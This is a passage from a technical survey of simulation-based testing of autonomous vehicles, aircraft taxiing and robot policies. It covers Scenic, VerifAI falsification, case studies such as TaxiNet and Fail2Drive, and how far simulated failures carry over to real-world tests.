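- **The width of the arrangement.** Three cars side by side don't fit on a narrow road, so Scenic keeps only the parts of it that are close enough to another road to hold some of the cars.
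- **Reachability.** If a car must enter a junction within 10 seconds and can't exceed 12 metres per second, it has to start within 120 metres of the junction.

Pruning reduced the number of samples drawn by a factor of three or more in some tests. It works because Scenic doesn't allow an `if` statement outside a behaviour to depend on a random value, so Scenic can work out how the objects relate to one another before it draws any samples.

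Requirements on what happens during a run take more computation to check. For example, Scenic can check that a car eventually enters the junction only by running the simulator, so each rejection wastes a simulation. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) describes tools that instead use a solver to compute values that satisfy all the constraints. This avoids rejected samples, but the solution is not necessarily a random sample from the distribution the tester intended.

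### True shapes and hidden cars in Scenic 3

Early versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. They could not put a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because the two boxes would overlap. They also ignored anything blocking the view, so they could label a car behind a building as visible. Scenic 3, presented in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023), fixes both problems by using the exact three-dimensional shape of each object and tracing rays from the viewer to check what is visible. Exact geometry is slow to compute, so quick checks handle the simple cases first, which can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

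Scenic 3 also accepts requirements in linear temporal logic, which describes the order of events. One line is enough to demand that a crossing car stays hidden until it is less than 75 metres away:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

Vin and colleagues tested a robot vacuum cleaner in random furnished rooms, requiring it to clean more than a third of the floor within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations for each number of toys on the floor. Average robustness fell as they added toys, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 44 per cent of runs.

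### The first experiments, on a car detector

Fremont and colleagues first used Scenic to test SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in images. They generated scenes with Scenic and rendered them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that it finds. After training on 4,000 images of ordinary scenes, the network had a precision of 85.7 per cent at noon in sunshine but 72.8 per cent at midnight in rain. Recall fell only from 94.3 to 92.8 per cent, so the additional errors were mostly extra or misplaced boxes.

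They then tried to improve a network trained on 5,000 images from an existing dataset. They replaced 250 of the images with Scenic scenes in which one car partly hides another, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

| Training images | Precision, original test set | Recall, original test set | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset only | 72.9 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
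| 5 per cent replaced | 73.1 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about six points, with no loss elsewhere. But the same program generated both the new training images and the test images of overlapping cars, so the experiment doesn't show how much the network would improve on them in real traffic.

Scenic also helped them find the cause of a single mistake, an image in which the network detected three cars instead of one. They wrote variations of the scene that changed one feature at a time. With a new background, precision was still 50.5 per cent, but with other car models and colours it rose to 80.3 per cent. Further variations showed that closeness to the camera also mattered. They replaced a tenth of the training set with images of close cars, and precision on ordinary scenes rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell by about one point. When they instead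 made new training data by cropping, flipping and blurring the original image, precision fell to 78.7 per cent.

### ScenicRules and the choice of scenarios

The ScenicRules benchmark combines the 19 driving rules described earlier with 227 Scenic programs. Chang and colleagues wrote a generator that turns a short list of manoeuvres and positions into a program. With up to three other road users, there are more than a million combinations, so they chose a small set such that every other combination is similar to one in the set. For scenes with two other cars and a pedestrian, they selected 100 of 3,232 combinations, and each of the rest differs from a selected one in at most two of seven attributes. They made 200 programs for common situations this way and based the other 27 on collision reports from California.

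The experiments covered a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 simulations per program. The table gives the share of runs that broke at least one rule, followed by the average error value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6%, 0.127 | 96.9%, 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4%, 0.124 | 97.7%, 0.161 |
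| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3%, 0.470 | 96.5%, 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0%, 0.265 | 92.7%, 0.105 |

The rules also cover things like staying near the centre of the lane, so these figures are not crash rates. The planner did better in common situations and the trained policy did better in near-accidents, so a tester who used only one kind of scenario could pick the wrong system for the other.

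### Language models that write Scenic

Chang and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the collision reports into programs. Each program took about 30 seconds, and a person usually needed to make only small corrections, mostly to complicated positions or behaviours.

In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) measured how well 13 models write Scenic programs from 30 written descriptions without corrections. When GPT-4o received only the description, none of its programs compiled. When it also received documentation, reasoning steps and the three most similar examples from a library, 87 per cent compiled and 70 per cent produced a simulation. The examples probably matter so much because models have little Scenic code to learn from. The researchers' collection of 146 programs is one of the largest public ones, and they had to update many older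 programs to the current syntax.

A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. A small model, Qwen2.5Coder 1.5B, produced a simulation for 83 per cent of the descriptions, more than GPT-4o, but often left out important elements or added extra ones. Eleven researchers rated the results of five models, and GPT-4o came first with 52.8 points out of 100, compared with 93.8 for the human-written reference programs. Programs that didn't run apparently scored zero. If so, the 20 GPT-4o programs that ran averaged about 79, and the programs that didn't run account for most of the gap between GPT-4o and the reference programs. All five models together scored 337 out of 500 on easy descriptions and 120 on hard ones. Newer models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

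Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, used a language model to turn 123 descriptions, from sources such as vehicle regulations and crash reports, into Scenic programs. Their tool first splits each description into the map and weather, the road layout, the tested car, the other road users and the restrictions. It then writes the code for one part at a time, giving the model all the code written so far so that the parts fit together. About 76 per cent of the programs compiled, compared with 30 per cent for a method that assembles stored pieces of code and 16 per cent for one that writes the whole program at once.

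When a language model writes a Scenic program, an unnoticed mistake is worse than a compilation error. If the model leaves out a pedestrian that the scenario was meant to include, the car can pass the test without ever encountering one.

### Scenic with Autoware, and the OpenSCENARIO standard

In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) connected Scenic to Autoware, an open-source driving system that also runs on real vehicles. Autoware and its simulator use a different map format from Scenic, so they wrote a converter. Scenic sets the car's start and destination, and Autoware does all the driving. The simulator advances one step only when Scenic triggers it, which keeps the other road users' behaviour synchronised with the simulation.

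They tested a car running Autoware at a junction where buildings hide the crossing traffic. In the simpler program, the other car started anywhere on its approach road after a random delay. A more constrained program placed it near the junction and released it as the Autoware car approached. A run counted as a close call if the two cars crossed the same point within two seconds of each other or came within three seconds of a collision. The simpler program produced 10 close calls in 25 runs and the constrained one produced 20, but all 20 were of the first kind, while the simpler program produced both kinds.

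OpenSCENARIO is the car industry's standard format for scenarios. Its 1.x versions describe a single concrete test, such as one in which a car starts at a given point and changes lane at a given time. Version 2.0 can also describe a family of tests through constraints, but according to *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, it leaves the method of generating those tests to the user. Two tools can therefore produce different mixtures of tests from the same file, whereas a Scenic program also fixes how often each test should occur. OpenSCENARIO has the advantage of existing support. Autoware's test software could already read version 1.2, but Ito and Azumi had to extend it for Scenic.

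### Where the probabilities come from

A Scenic program can look precise even when its author knows little about the environment it describes. Fremont and colleagues tested a simple driving program that turns right at a junction while another car runs a red light. The tested car's light turned green when the two cars were between 10 and 30 metres apart, with every distance equally likely. The cars came within 5 metres of each other in about 21 per cent of runs on one map and 17 per cent on another. Most of these failures happened when the light changed at distances of 15 to 25 metres. If the program had used only that range, the failure rate could have nearly doubled without any change to the car.

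A falsifier needs only the limits of each range, not the probabilities inside it, but a range that is too narrow still hides failures.

Some of the probabilities in a program can come from data. In the car-detector experiments, the colours followed real sales statistics, but the 13 car models were all equally likely. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a more systematic method for describing the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In its example, a network recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86 per cent on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7 per cent with Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs.

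Real operating conditions have many attributes, and a full table for ten attributes with five values each would need almost ten million probabilities. Wiesbrock asks the engineer only to give the overall frequency of each value and describe how attributes depend on one another, such as temperatures being higher in summer. An algorithm then fills in the remaining probabilities, and testers can draw representative test cases from the resulting distribution. He demonstrates the method on driverless trains.

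The overall frequency of each condition is easier to find than how often conditions occur together. Suppose 20 per cent of driving is in rain and 40 per cent is at night. Rainy nights could then make up anything from 0 to 20 per cent of driving, and would make up 8 per cent if rain and darkness were independent. If a car detector does worst on rainy nights, its expected number of mistakes depends heavily on that share. The engineer has to guess the share unless it can be estimated from recorded drives or weather data.

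## VerifAI and the testing of learned perception in the control loop

A Scenic program can generate any number of test scenes, and the VerifAI toolkit searches them for those in which a network's mistake leads to a crash.

### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

Searching over the pixels of a camera image is hard partly because a single image can contain over a million numbers. If the search changed pixels freely, nearly all of its images would also look like static, which no working camera on a road would record. Algorithms that start from a real photograph can find a tiny change that makes a network misclassify it. But no cloud, shadow or coat of paint changes exactly those pixels, so an engineer can't learn from the result which real conditions are dangerous.

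Dreossi and colleagues instead search over a short list of features that describe the scene, such as the time of day or the position of a parked car, and the simulator renders the images. They call this list a semantic feature space. Every image then shows a scene that could exist, although it may still differ from a photograph of that scene.

In the test that exposed the problem with orange cars, the search could vary the position and orientation of every object, the broken-down car's colour, and the test car's cruising speed and reaction time. VerifAI's *Basic Usage*, part of the toolkit's documentation, sets up a similar test with 13 features. Three of them set the broken-down car's colour, with red ranging from 0.5 to 1, green from 0.25 to 0.75 and blue from 0 to 0.5. These ranges include orange but not bright blue, so this search could not find a failure that only a blue car causes.

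### How VerifAI runs a search

1. The tester defines the features, either in Python or in a Scenic program. In Scenic, writing `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` instead of `Range(5, 15)` lets VerifAI choose that value. A program can therefore draw car colours from sales statistics while an optimiser chooses the distance between the cars.
2. A sampler picks a value for each feature.
3. VerifAI sends the values to the simulator over a network connection, and the simulator sends back the trajectory.
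4. A monitor scores the trajectory, using either a formula in metric temporal logic or a function that the tester has written.
5. VerifAI records the features and the score of each violation in an error table. An active sampler uses the scores to choose the next values.

Passive samplers ignore the scores. Uniform random sampling is the simplest, but by chance it leaves gaps and clusters. Halton sampling covers a range more evenly. For the first feature, it can write the run number in base 2, reverse the digits and put them after the point. Runs 1 to 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in base 2, which become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8. For a time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, these fractions give noon, 9 am, 3 pm and 7.30 am. Each further feature uses a different prime number as its base.

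VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists three active samplers: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. The cross-entropy sampler divides each feature's range into equal buckets and concentrates on those where it has found violations. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added a multi-armed bandit sampler to make the search explore more. For each feature, this sampler picks a bucket based on the share of the bucket's runs that violated the requirement, plus a bonus for few trials. The tree search in adaptive stress testing picks a seed in much the same way.

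The bandit sampler chooses a bucket for each feature separately, which wastes runs when features interact. Suppose a network fails at 8 am under dark cloud and at 2 pm under a clear sky. The sampler will learn to favour both times and both kinds of sky, so it will also try clear mornings and cloudy afternoons.

Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers on seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 30 minutes for each. The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its counterexamples covered more of the feature space than those from cross-entropy. Running five simulators in parallel gave 2.7 to 5 times as many simulations.

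In another test, the car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other vehicles at a junction. With the five requirements ranked in a rulebook and five simulators running, the bandit sampler found a scene that violated all five. The cross-entropy sampler was given a single requirement that failed only if all five did, and it found no violation. The two runs differed in both the sampler and the score. The score may matter more, because only the bandit sampler's score rewarded violating some of the requirements.

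The error table helps the tester find what the failures have in common. For features with an order, such as distance, VerifAI can apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the failing scenes vary most. For features without an order, such as car model, it finds the most frequent values. The example settings in the documentation save only the violations, which isn't enough to identify a cause. If nine in ten failures happen in dry weather, that may only be because nine in ten runs were dry.

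### Finding where perception decides the outcome

Simulating a whole drive takes much longer than giving a network one picture. Compositional falsification, the method behind the braking example at the start, takes advantage of this by first working out where a mistake by the network could matter. Dreossi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Replace the network with an idealised one that is always right, and simulate many starting speeds and distances. Call the set of safe starts $U^+$.
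2. Do the same with an idealised network that is always wrong. Call the set of safe starts $U^-$.
3. Compute the region of uncertainty, $U^+ \setminus U^-$, which contains the starts that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with useless perception.
4. Give the real network pictures that match the starts in this region, and note which ones it misclassifies.
5. Run the complete system with those pictures.

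The first two steps need no images, so they search over only two numbers. They also sort the other starting conditions into two groups. If the car crashes even with perfect perception, the fault lies in the controller or the brakes, or the obstacle was too close. If the car stops even when the network is always wrong, a misclassification from that starting condition is probably harmless.

In the braking example, the starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph and the distance from 0 to 60 metres. The car relies on radar up to 30 metres, so only longer distances could fall in the region of uncertainty. One starting point in this region was 25 mph at 40 metres.

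The network was AlexNet, an image classifier. Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1: the stationary vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran AlexNet on 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these features and fitted a simple function to its outputs. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road and recognise those in either lane. At a distance of 40 metres (0.2 on their scale) and a brightness of 0.2, the fitted function predicted mistakes for sideways positions between 0.4 and 0.5. They therefore ran the braking system with a picture at position 0.5, and the car crashed.

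The table gives the robustness of this run and seven others. The requirement is that the distance to the vehicle stays above zero, so the robustness is the smallest distance in metres. The large negative values suggest that the simulated car keeps driving through the obstacle.

| Starting speed and distance | Stationary vehicle | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Missed | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Missed | −23.86 |
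| 27 mph, 45 m | Moved sideways and recognised | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Missed | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Moved sideways and recognised | 12.41 |
| 28 mph, 50 m | Missed | 9.93 |
| 25 mph, 45 m | Missed | 7.67 |
| 24 mph, 35 m | Missed | 7.40 |

The car either stops with at least 7 metres to spare or overshoots by more than 20 metres, so none of these robustness scores is close to zero. A search guided only by robustness might therefore have little indication that a crash is near. The region of uncertainty is a better place to start the search.

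The method also avoids wasting effort on mistakes that can't affect the car's behaviour. Inception-v3, a stronger network, misclassified one picture in the middle of a group it otherwise classified correctly. The vehicle in that picture was 4.88 metres away, a distance at which the car uses radar instead of the network.

The method's weak point is its assumption that an always-wrong network is the worst case. This seems reasonable for this car, where being wrong means never detecting the vehicle ahead. In another system, a network whose outputs alternate between right and wrong might make the controller switch back and forth, causing a crash that neither an always-right nor an always-wrong network would cause. If the network outputs a measurement instead of a yes or no, "always wrong" has no single meaning, because the measurement can be off by any amount in either direction.

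### An aircraft that follows the centreline

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, uses a network of this kind. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane. The Berkeley testers didn't know which images Boeing had used to train the network, so they couldn't predict its gaps.

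Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team also wanted to test starts up to 8 metres away, so they gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get there. With $d(t)$ for the distance from the centreline, the requirement is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(d \le 1.5)$$

Each run lasts 30 seconds. The rule for "eventually" takes the best moment in the first 10 seconds from which to start checking, and the last one is always at least as good as any other because it leaves the fewest instants to check. The robustness is therefore

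$$\rho = \min_{10 \le t \le 30}\big(1.5 - d(t)\big)$$

The six features of the search space were the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. A Scenic program placed the aircraft anywhere in a 2,000-metre stretch, with a heading up to 30 degrees from the centreline, and set the time between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the runs were dry. The team chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time.

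Random sampling found failures without guided search. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet violated the requirement in 45 per cent, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. These rates do not apply to ordinary taxiing, because few aircraft start 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it.

To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted robustness against each feature. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. Performance was similar along most of the runway, but between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres robustness fell to around −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. According to the airport map, another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

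The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness alone couldn't be the reason, because it did very well at noon. When the team compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

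They tested this explanation with a second Scenic program that kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed, and used Halton sampling to vary the time of day. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in the simulator, which would be impossible on a real runway in sunshine. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared with shadows off. This is better evidence than the plots give for the other causes, because the two sets of runs differed only in the shadows.

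The team then repeated the failing runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them met the requirement, so the network, not the controller, caused the failures. Running the system with perfect perception is the first half of compositional falsification, and it works even when no one can define an always-wrong network.

The original list of features included a tyre mark on the runway, but the team dropped it after finding that it had a negligible effect.

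Retraining the network on images generated with Scenic raised the share of runs that met the requirement from 55 to 86 per cent. Fremont and colleagues say this is still clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

The team also ran the cross-entropy sampler on one of the retrained versions. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned 79 per cent of its probability to starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres and another 16 per cent to the 200 metres before that, locating the runway crossing without a map. If the team had started with this sampler on the original network, they might have found the crossing and missed the shadow. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also reports good results from simple sampling. It samples starting states together with the random inputs of a learned substitute for the perception system, and uniform sampling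 finds most of the failing trajectories.

### Policies with no separate perception system

Swapping in the true position works only if the system has separate perception and control stages. Many newer driving systems and robots are instead end-to-end, with one network turning camera images directly into a planned path or motor commands.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven learned driving models in CARLA on 100 pairs of routes, which they built by hand rather than by searching for failures. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other makes a single change to it, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal or removing the cones from a construction site. The models' success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. A rule-based driver with access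 to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

One of the seven models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of camera images. Its success rate still fell from 85 to 58 per cent. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, the model's score on those routes dropped from 100 to 0. Perfect perception therefore didn't fix this model's failures as it had fixed TaxiNet's. The model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, not a blocked lane. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and a laser sensor, made a similar mistake on a road blocked by vehicles. It detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed.

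Other failures did involve perception. In one scenario, a wall blocked the road, and in most cases it was printed with a photograph of a road. The four strongest models all dropped from near-perfect scores to zero, and some planned a path into the photograph.

Training on difficult scenes can improve an offline score without making the car much safer. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports on UniAD, another end-to-end driving model. After further training, its planned path three seconds ahead was on average 1.99 metres from the reference path, down from 16.77 metres. In closed-loop tests, however, its collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent.

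For robots, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, used a true search to test three models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's movements. The search varied 25 features, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. A repair step kept each scene consistent with the instruction, so if the task was to pick up the bowl next to the plate, the bowl stayed near the plate.

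Each search had 3,200 runs, four for each scene. To keep the search from finding the same failure repeatedly, Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations at the start of each run and reduced them to two numbers, which placed the scene in a 100-by-100 grid. The optimiser, CMA-ES, received a higher reward for a failure in a part of the grid where it had found few. Without this higher reward, CMA-ES kept returning to a few arrangements.

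| Model | Success on the standard tasks | Success on scenes from the search |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 38.0% |

The right-hand column is less informative than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues kept a scene only if the robot both succeeded and failed at least once in its four runs. They wanted successful runs to train on, but this rule alone pushes the success rate towards the middle. A side experiment gives stronger evidence of fragility. When they drew every feature uniformly from its full valid range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that no scene met the rule.

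The features that matter differ between systems, so a tester can't just reuse a list that worked before. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that its robot policies succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time under different shadows, colour temperatures and light levels, but usually needed the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. A search over time of day and clouds, like the one used for TaxiNet, would have found little wrong with these policies.

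## Whether simulated failures occur in the real world

The failures in the taxiing, driving and robot tests above all happened in simulators, so an engineer still has to find out which would also happen in the real world. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulated failure that does not occur in reality is a false alarm, while a real failure that the simulator does not reproduce creates false confidence. An error in any part of the simulator can cause either.

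| What the simulator gets wrong | False alarm | False confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Simulated tyres grip less than real ones, so the car slides into an obstacle | The simulated car turns more tightly than the real one and clears an obstacle |
| Images | An artificial-looking wall confuses the network | The simulated camera has no glare or noise, so the network never misses a pedestrian |
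| Other road users | A simulated driver never brakes for the car ahead | Every simulated driver makes room for the tested car's mistakes |
| Timing | An overloaded test computer delivers images late | The simulator pauses while the driving software computes, so the car never brakes late |

Timing errors are easy to overlook because nothing on the screen looks wrong. But a car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, so a timing error that small is enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

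### One simulator, wrong in both directions

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a simulated copy of a small car and the indoor tracks it drives on. They tested an end-to-end driving network that uses a camera and a driving system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor, then plans a path around them.

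They also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In the first, the real car drives on the real track, but the driving system receives simulated images. In the second, called mixed reality, the system receives real sensor data with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

| Test | Real world | Simulation | Real car, simulated images | Mixed reality |
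|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation produced false alarms about the network on one track and missed its real failures on the other. The network in the first row did no better with a real car, so the simulated images must have caused those failures. Perception was also responsible in the second row. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, it passed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track.

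The simulator also got the physics wrong. In left turns, the real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres, 0.81 metres more than the simulated car's, but this mattered less than the images did. It might matter more for a full-sized car at speed, where braking distance and grip often determine whether the car crashes.

### A search looks for the simulator's mistakes

An optimiser searches for scenarios with low scores, whether a score is low because of a real weakness in the system or an error in the simulator. It can therefore run into score-lowering simulator errors more often than random testing, which finds them only by chance.

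Suppose the car would really pass 3 metres from the obstacle in each of 1,000 test cases, and the simulator adds a random error to that distance with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A case picked at random has a 0.13 per cent chance of showing a collision, but the lowest of the 1,000 simulated distances is below zero 74 per cent of the time. A search that finds the lowest distance will therefore usually report a crash that can't happen. Errors in the other direction increase the simulated distance, so the search moves away from those cases and does nothing to uncover real failures that the errors hide.

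Adaptive stress testing can also find failures that come from flaws in the simulator. It scores only the likelihood of disturbances, so exploiting a flaw doesn't lower a failure's score. Replaying the counterexample won't expose the flaw, because the same simulator will reproduce the error. ARIsTEO can check its surrogate's counterexamples on the original simulator, but the only equivalent check on the simulator itself is a real-world test.

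### Seven test cases on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. In their scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross the road in front of the car, hesitates, and then walks on. They simulated 1,294 variations, of which about 2 per cent were unsafe. They picked seven cases, some unsafe in simulation and some safe, and ran them 23 times in total on a test track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

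| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing what to test. If its results were unrelated to real outcomes, a split at least this favourable to it would occur in fewer than one in 100 such experiments. This figure treats the runs as independent, which is not quite true of repeats of the same case. It is much less certain how often simulated failures also occur in the real world, because five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent.

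Fremont and colleagues trace the differences between simulated and track runs to the car's starting position, its dynamics, its sensor input and the timing of events. The pedestrian scenario is sensitive to all four. If the car arrives half a second late, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 0.7 metres further along, which may change whether the driving system decides to wait. Repeated runs of the same test also vary, so a safe track run doesn't prove the simulated failure was false.

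To compare whole trajectories, they used the Skorokhod distance, which tolerates small shifts in time:

$$d(x,y) = \inf_{r}\; \max\Big(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\;\; \sup_t \lVert x(t)-y(r(t))\rVert\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two trajectories, and $r$ matches each moment of one with a moment of the other, keeping the moments in order. Suppose the real car does exactly what the simulated one did, but half a second later. If both cars travel at 10 metres per second, their positions at the same clock time differ by 5 metres, but the Skorokhod distance is at most 0.5. Since the formula compares seconds with metres, the tester has to choose how many metres to treat as equivalent to one second.

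The single unsafe run among the simulated passes may matter more than the three false alarms. Passes made up 98 per cent of the simulated cases, so if one in 15 of them were really unsafe, they would contain about five times as many real failures as the flagged cases do. One run is far too little evidence for that rate, and the rate would be too high if the passes chosen for the track were closer to failing than most. But because passes are so much more common, even a low failure rate among them could mean more real failures than a high rate among the flagged cases.

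### Looking for the failure in recorded data

Track tests are slow and expensive. Car companies and researchers already have large collections of recorded drives, so a tester can instead look for a recording of the situation that caused the simulated failure and run the network on the real images. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) automates this search, using the Scenic program as the query.

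Their algorithm doesn't look at the images. It reads labels that give each road user's position and lane at every time step, along with a set of actions that the road user may have been performing, such as following its lane or turning left. A recording matches the program if

$$i_0 \in \mathrm{Supp}(\mathit{Init}) \quad\text{and}\quad o_j \in b_1(i_j)\times\dots\times b_n(i_j)\ \text{ at every step } j$$

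where $i_j$ is the recorded situation at step $j$ and $o_j$ is a combination of actions consistent with the labels. The first condition is that the program could have generated the opening scene. The second is that each object's action is one that its behaviour, $b_1$ to $b_n$, allows in that situation. Only possibility counts, so a scene that the program would almost never generate still matches.

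In one example, the program describes a car that follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lane. The program draws that distance at random between 1 and 15 metres. In the recording, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 14, 10, 6 and 1.4, and the car starts to change lane when the gap is 10 metres.

1. The algorithm assigns the objects in the program to recorded objects of the same type. It first tries the stationary car in the role of the moving one, which fails because the program never lets that car stand still. It then swaps the two.
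2. It turns each behaviour into a state machine whose states are the possible actions.
3. At 20 metres, the program allows only lane-following. From 14 metres on, the random distance could be larger or smaller than the gap, so both actions are possible. A solver works this out from the inequality.
4. At each step, the algorithm keeps the states that agree with the labels. Some state survives for each car at all five steps, so the recording matches.

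The tester chooses how many consecutive steps must match. The recording may contain other road users. Kim and colleagues prove that, taking the labels as given, the algorithm reports a match exactly when there is one.

The test covered four scenarios, with five 20-second clips for each. The method was right on 80 per cent of the clips and took 0.06 seconds on average. GPT-4o was right on 60 per cent in 41 seconds, and Claude 3.5 on 45 per cent in 6 seconds. The language models had a harder task because they had to process the video and also identify which object was which. Both models date from 2024, so the method's speed advantage is more likely to have lasted than its accuracy advantage.

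The algorithm's errors came from incorrect labels. In one clip, a prediction model had labelled a car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when it was simply turning left. The number of objects also limits the algorithm. Eight cars can be assigned to eight roles in 40,320 ways, and a query of that size timed out after 10 seconds.

A recording can also match the program without containing the lane change that caused trouble in simulation, because a car that follows its lane well behind a stationary one satisfies the program throughout. Running the network on a recording is only an offline test, so it can confirm that the network misses a pedestrian, but not that the car would then have hit them. If the query finds nothing, the situation may be too rare to appear in the dataset.

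### Simulators built from recordings

Recorded drives can also be used to build the simulator. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a huge number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. A program can then render the street from positions the camera never occupied. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) found that such images made simulated drives more like real ones than standard simulator graphics did, although they had only three runs of each kind.

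*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a high correlation between simulation and road tests for measures such as how well a car keeps to the centre of its lane. Each simulation replayed two seconds of a real drive, and then the driving system took over for eight. Eight seconds leaves little time for the simulated drive to diverge from the real one, so the result is weaker evidence about longer tests.

The main weakness of these simulators is that their images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on UniAD, one of four driving systems they tested. Its object detection score was 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on reconstructed images viewed from the recorded path and 0.242 on those viewed from 3 metres to the side. A falsifier that steers the car off its recorded path will therefore also give the driving system worse images.

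AETHER deals with this by marking each simulation step as trusted or not. For UniAD, a step counts as trusted if the car is within 3 metres of the recorded path and 10 degrees of the recorded direction. Across the four systems, 64 per cent of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in trusted steps, and Li and colleagues attribute those collisions to the driving system. That attribution goes a little too far, because the 3-metre limit comes from comparing detection with its level on the recorded path, which is already 30 per cent below the level on real images.

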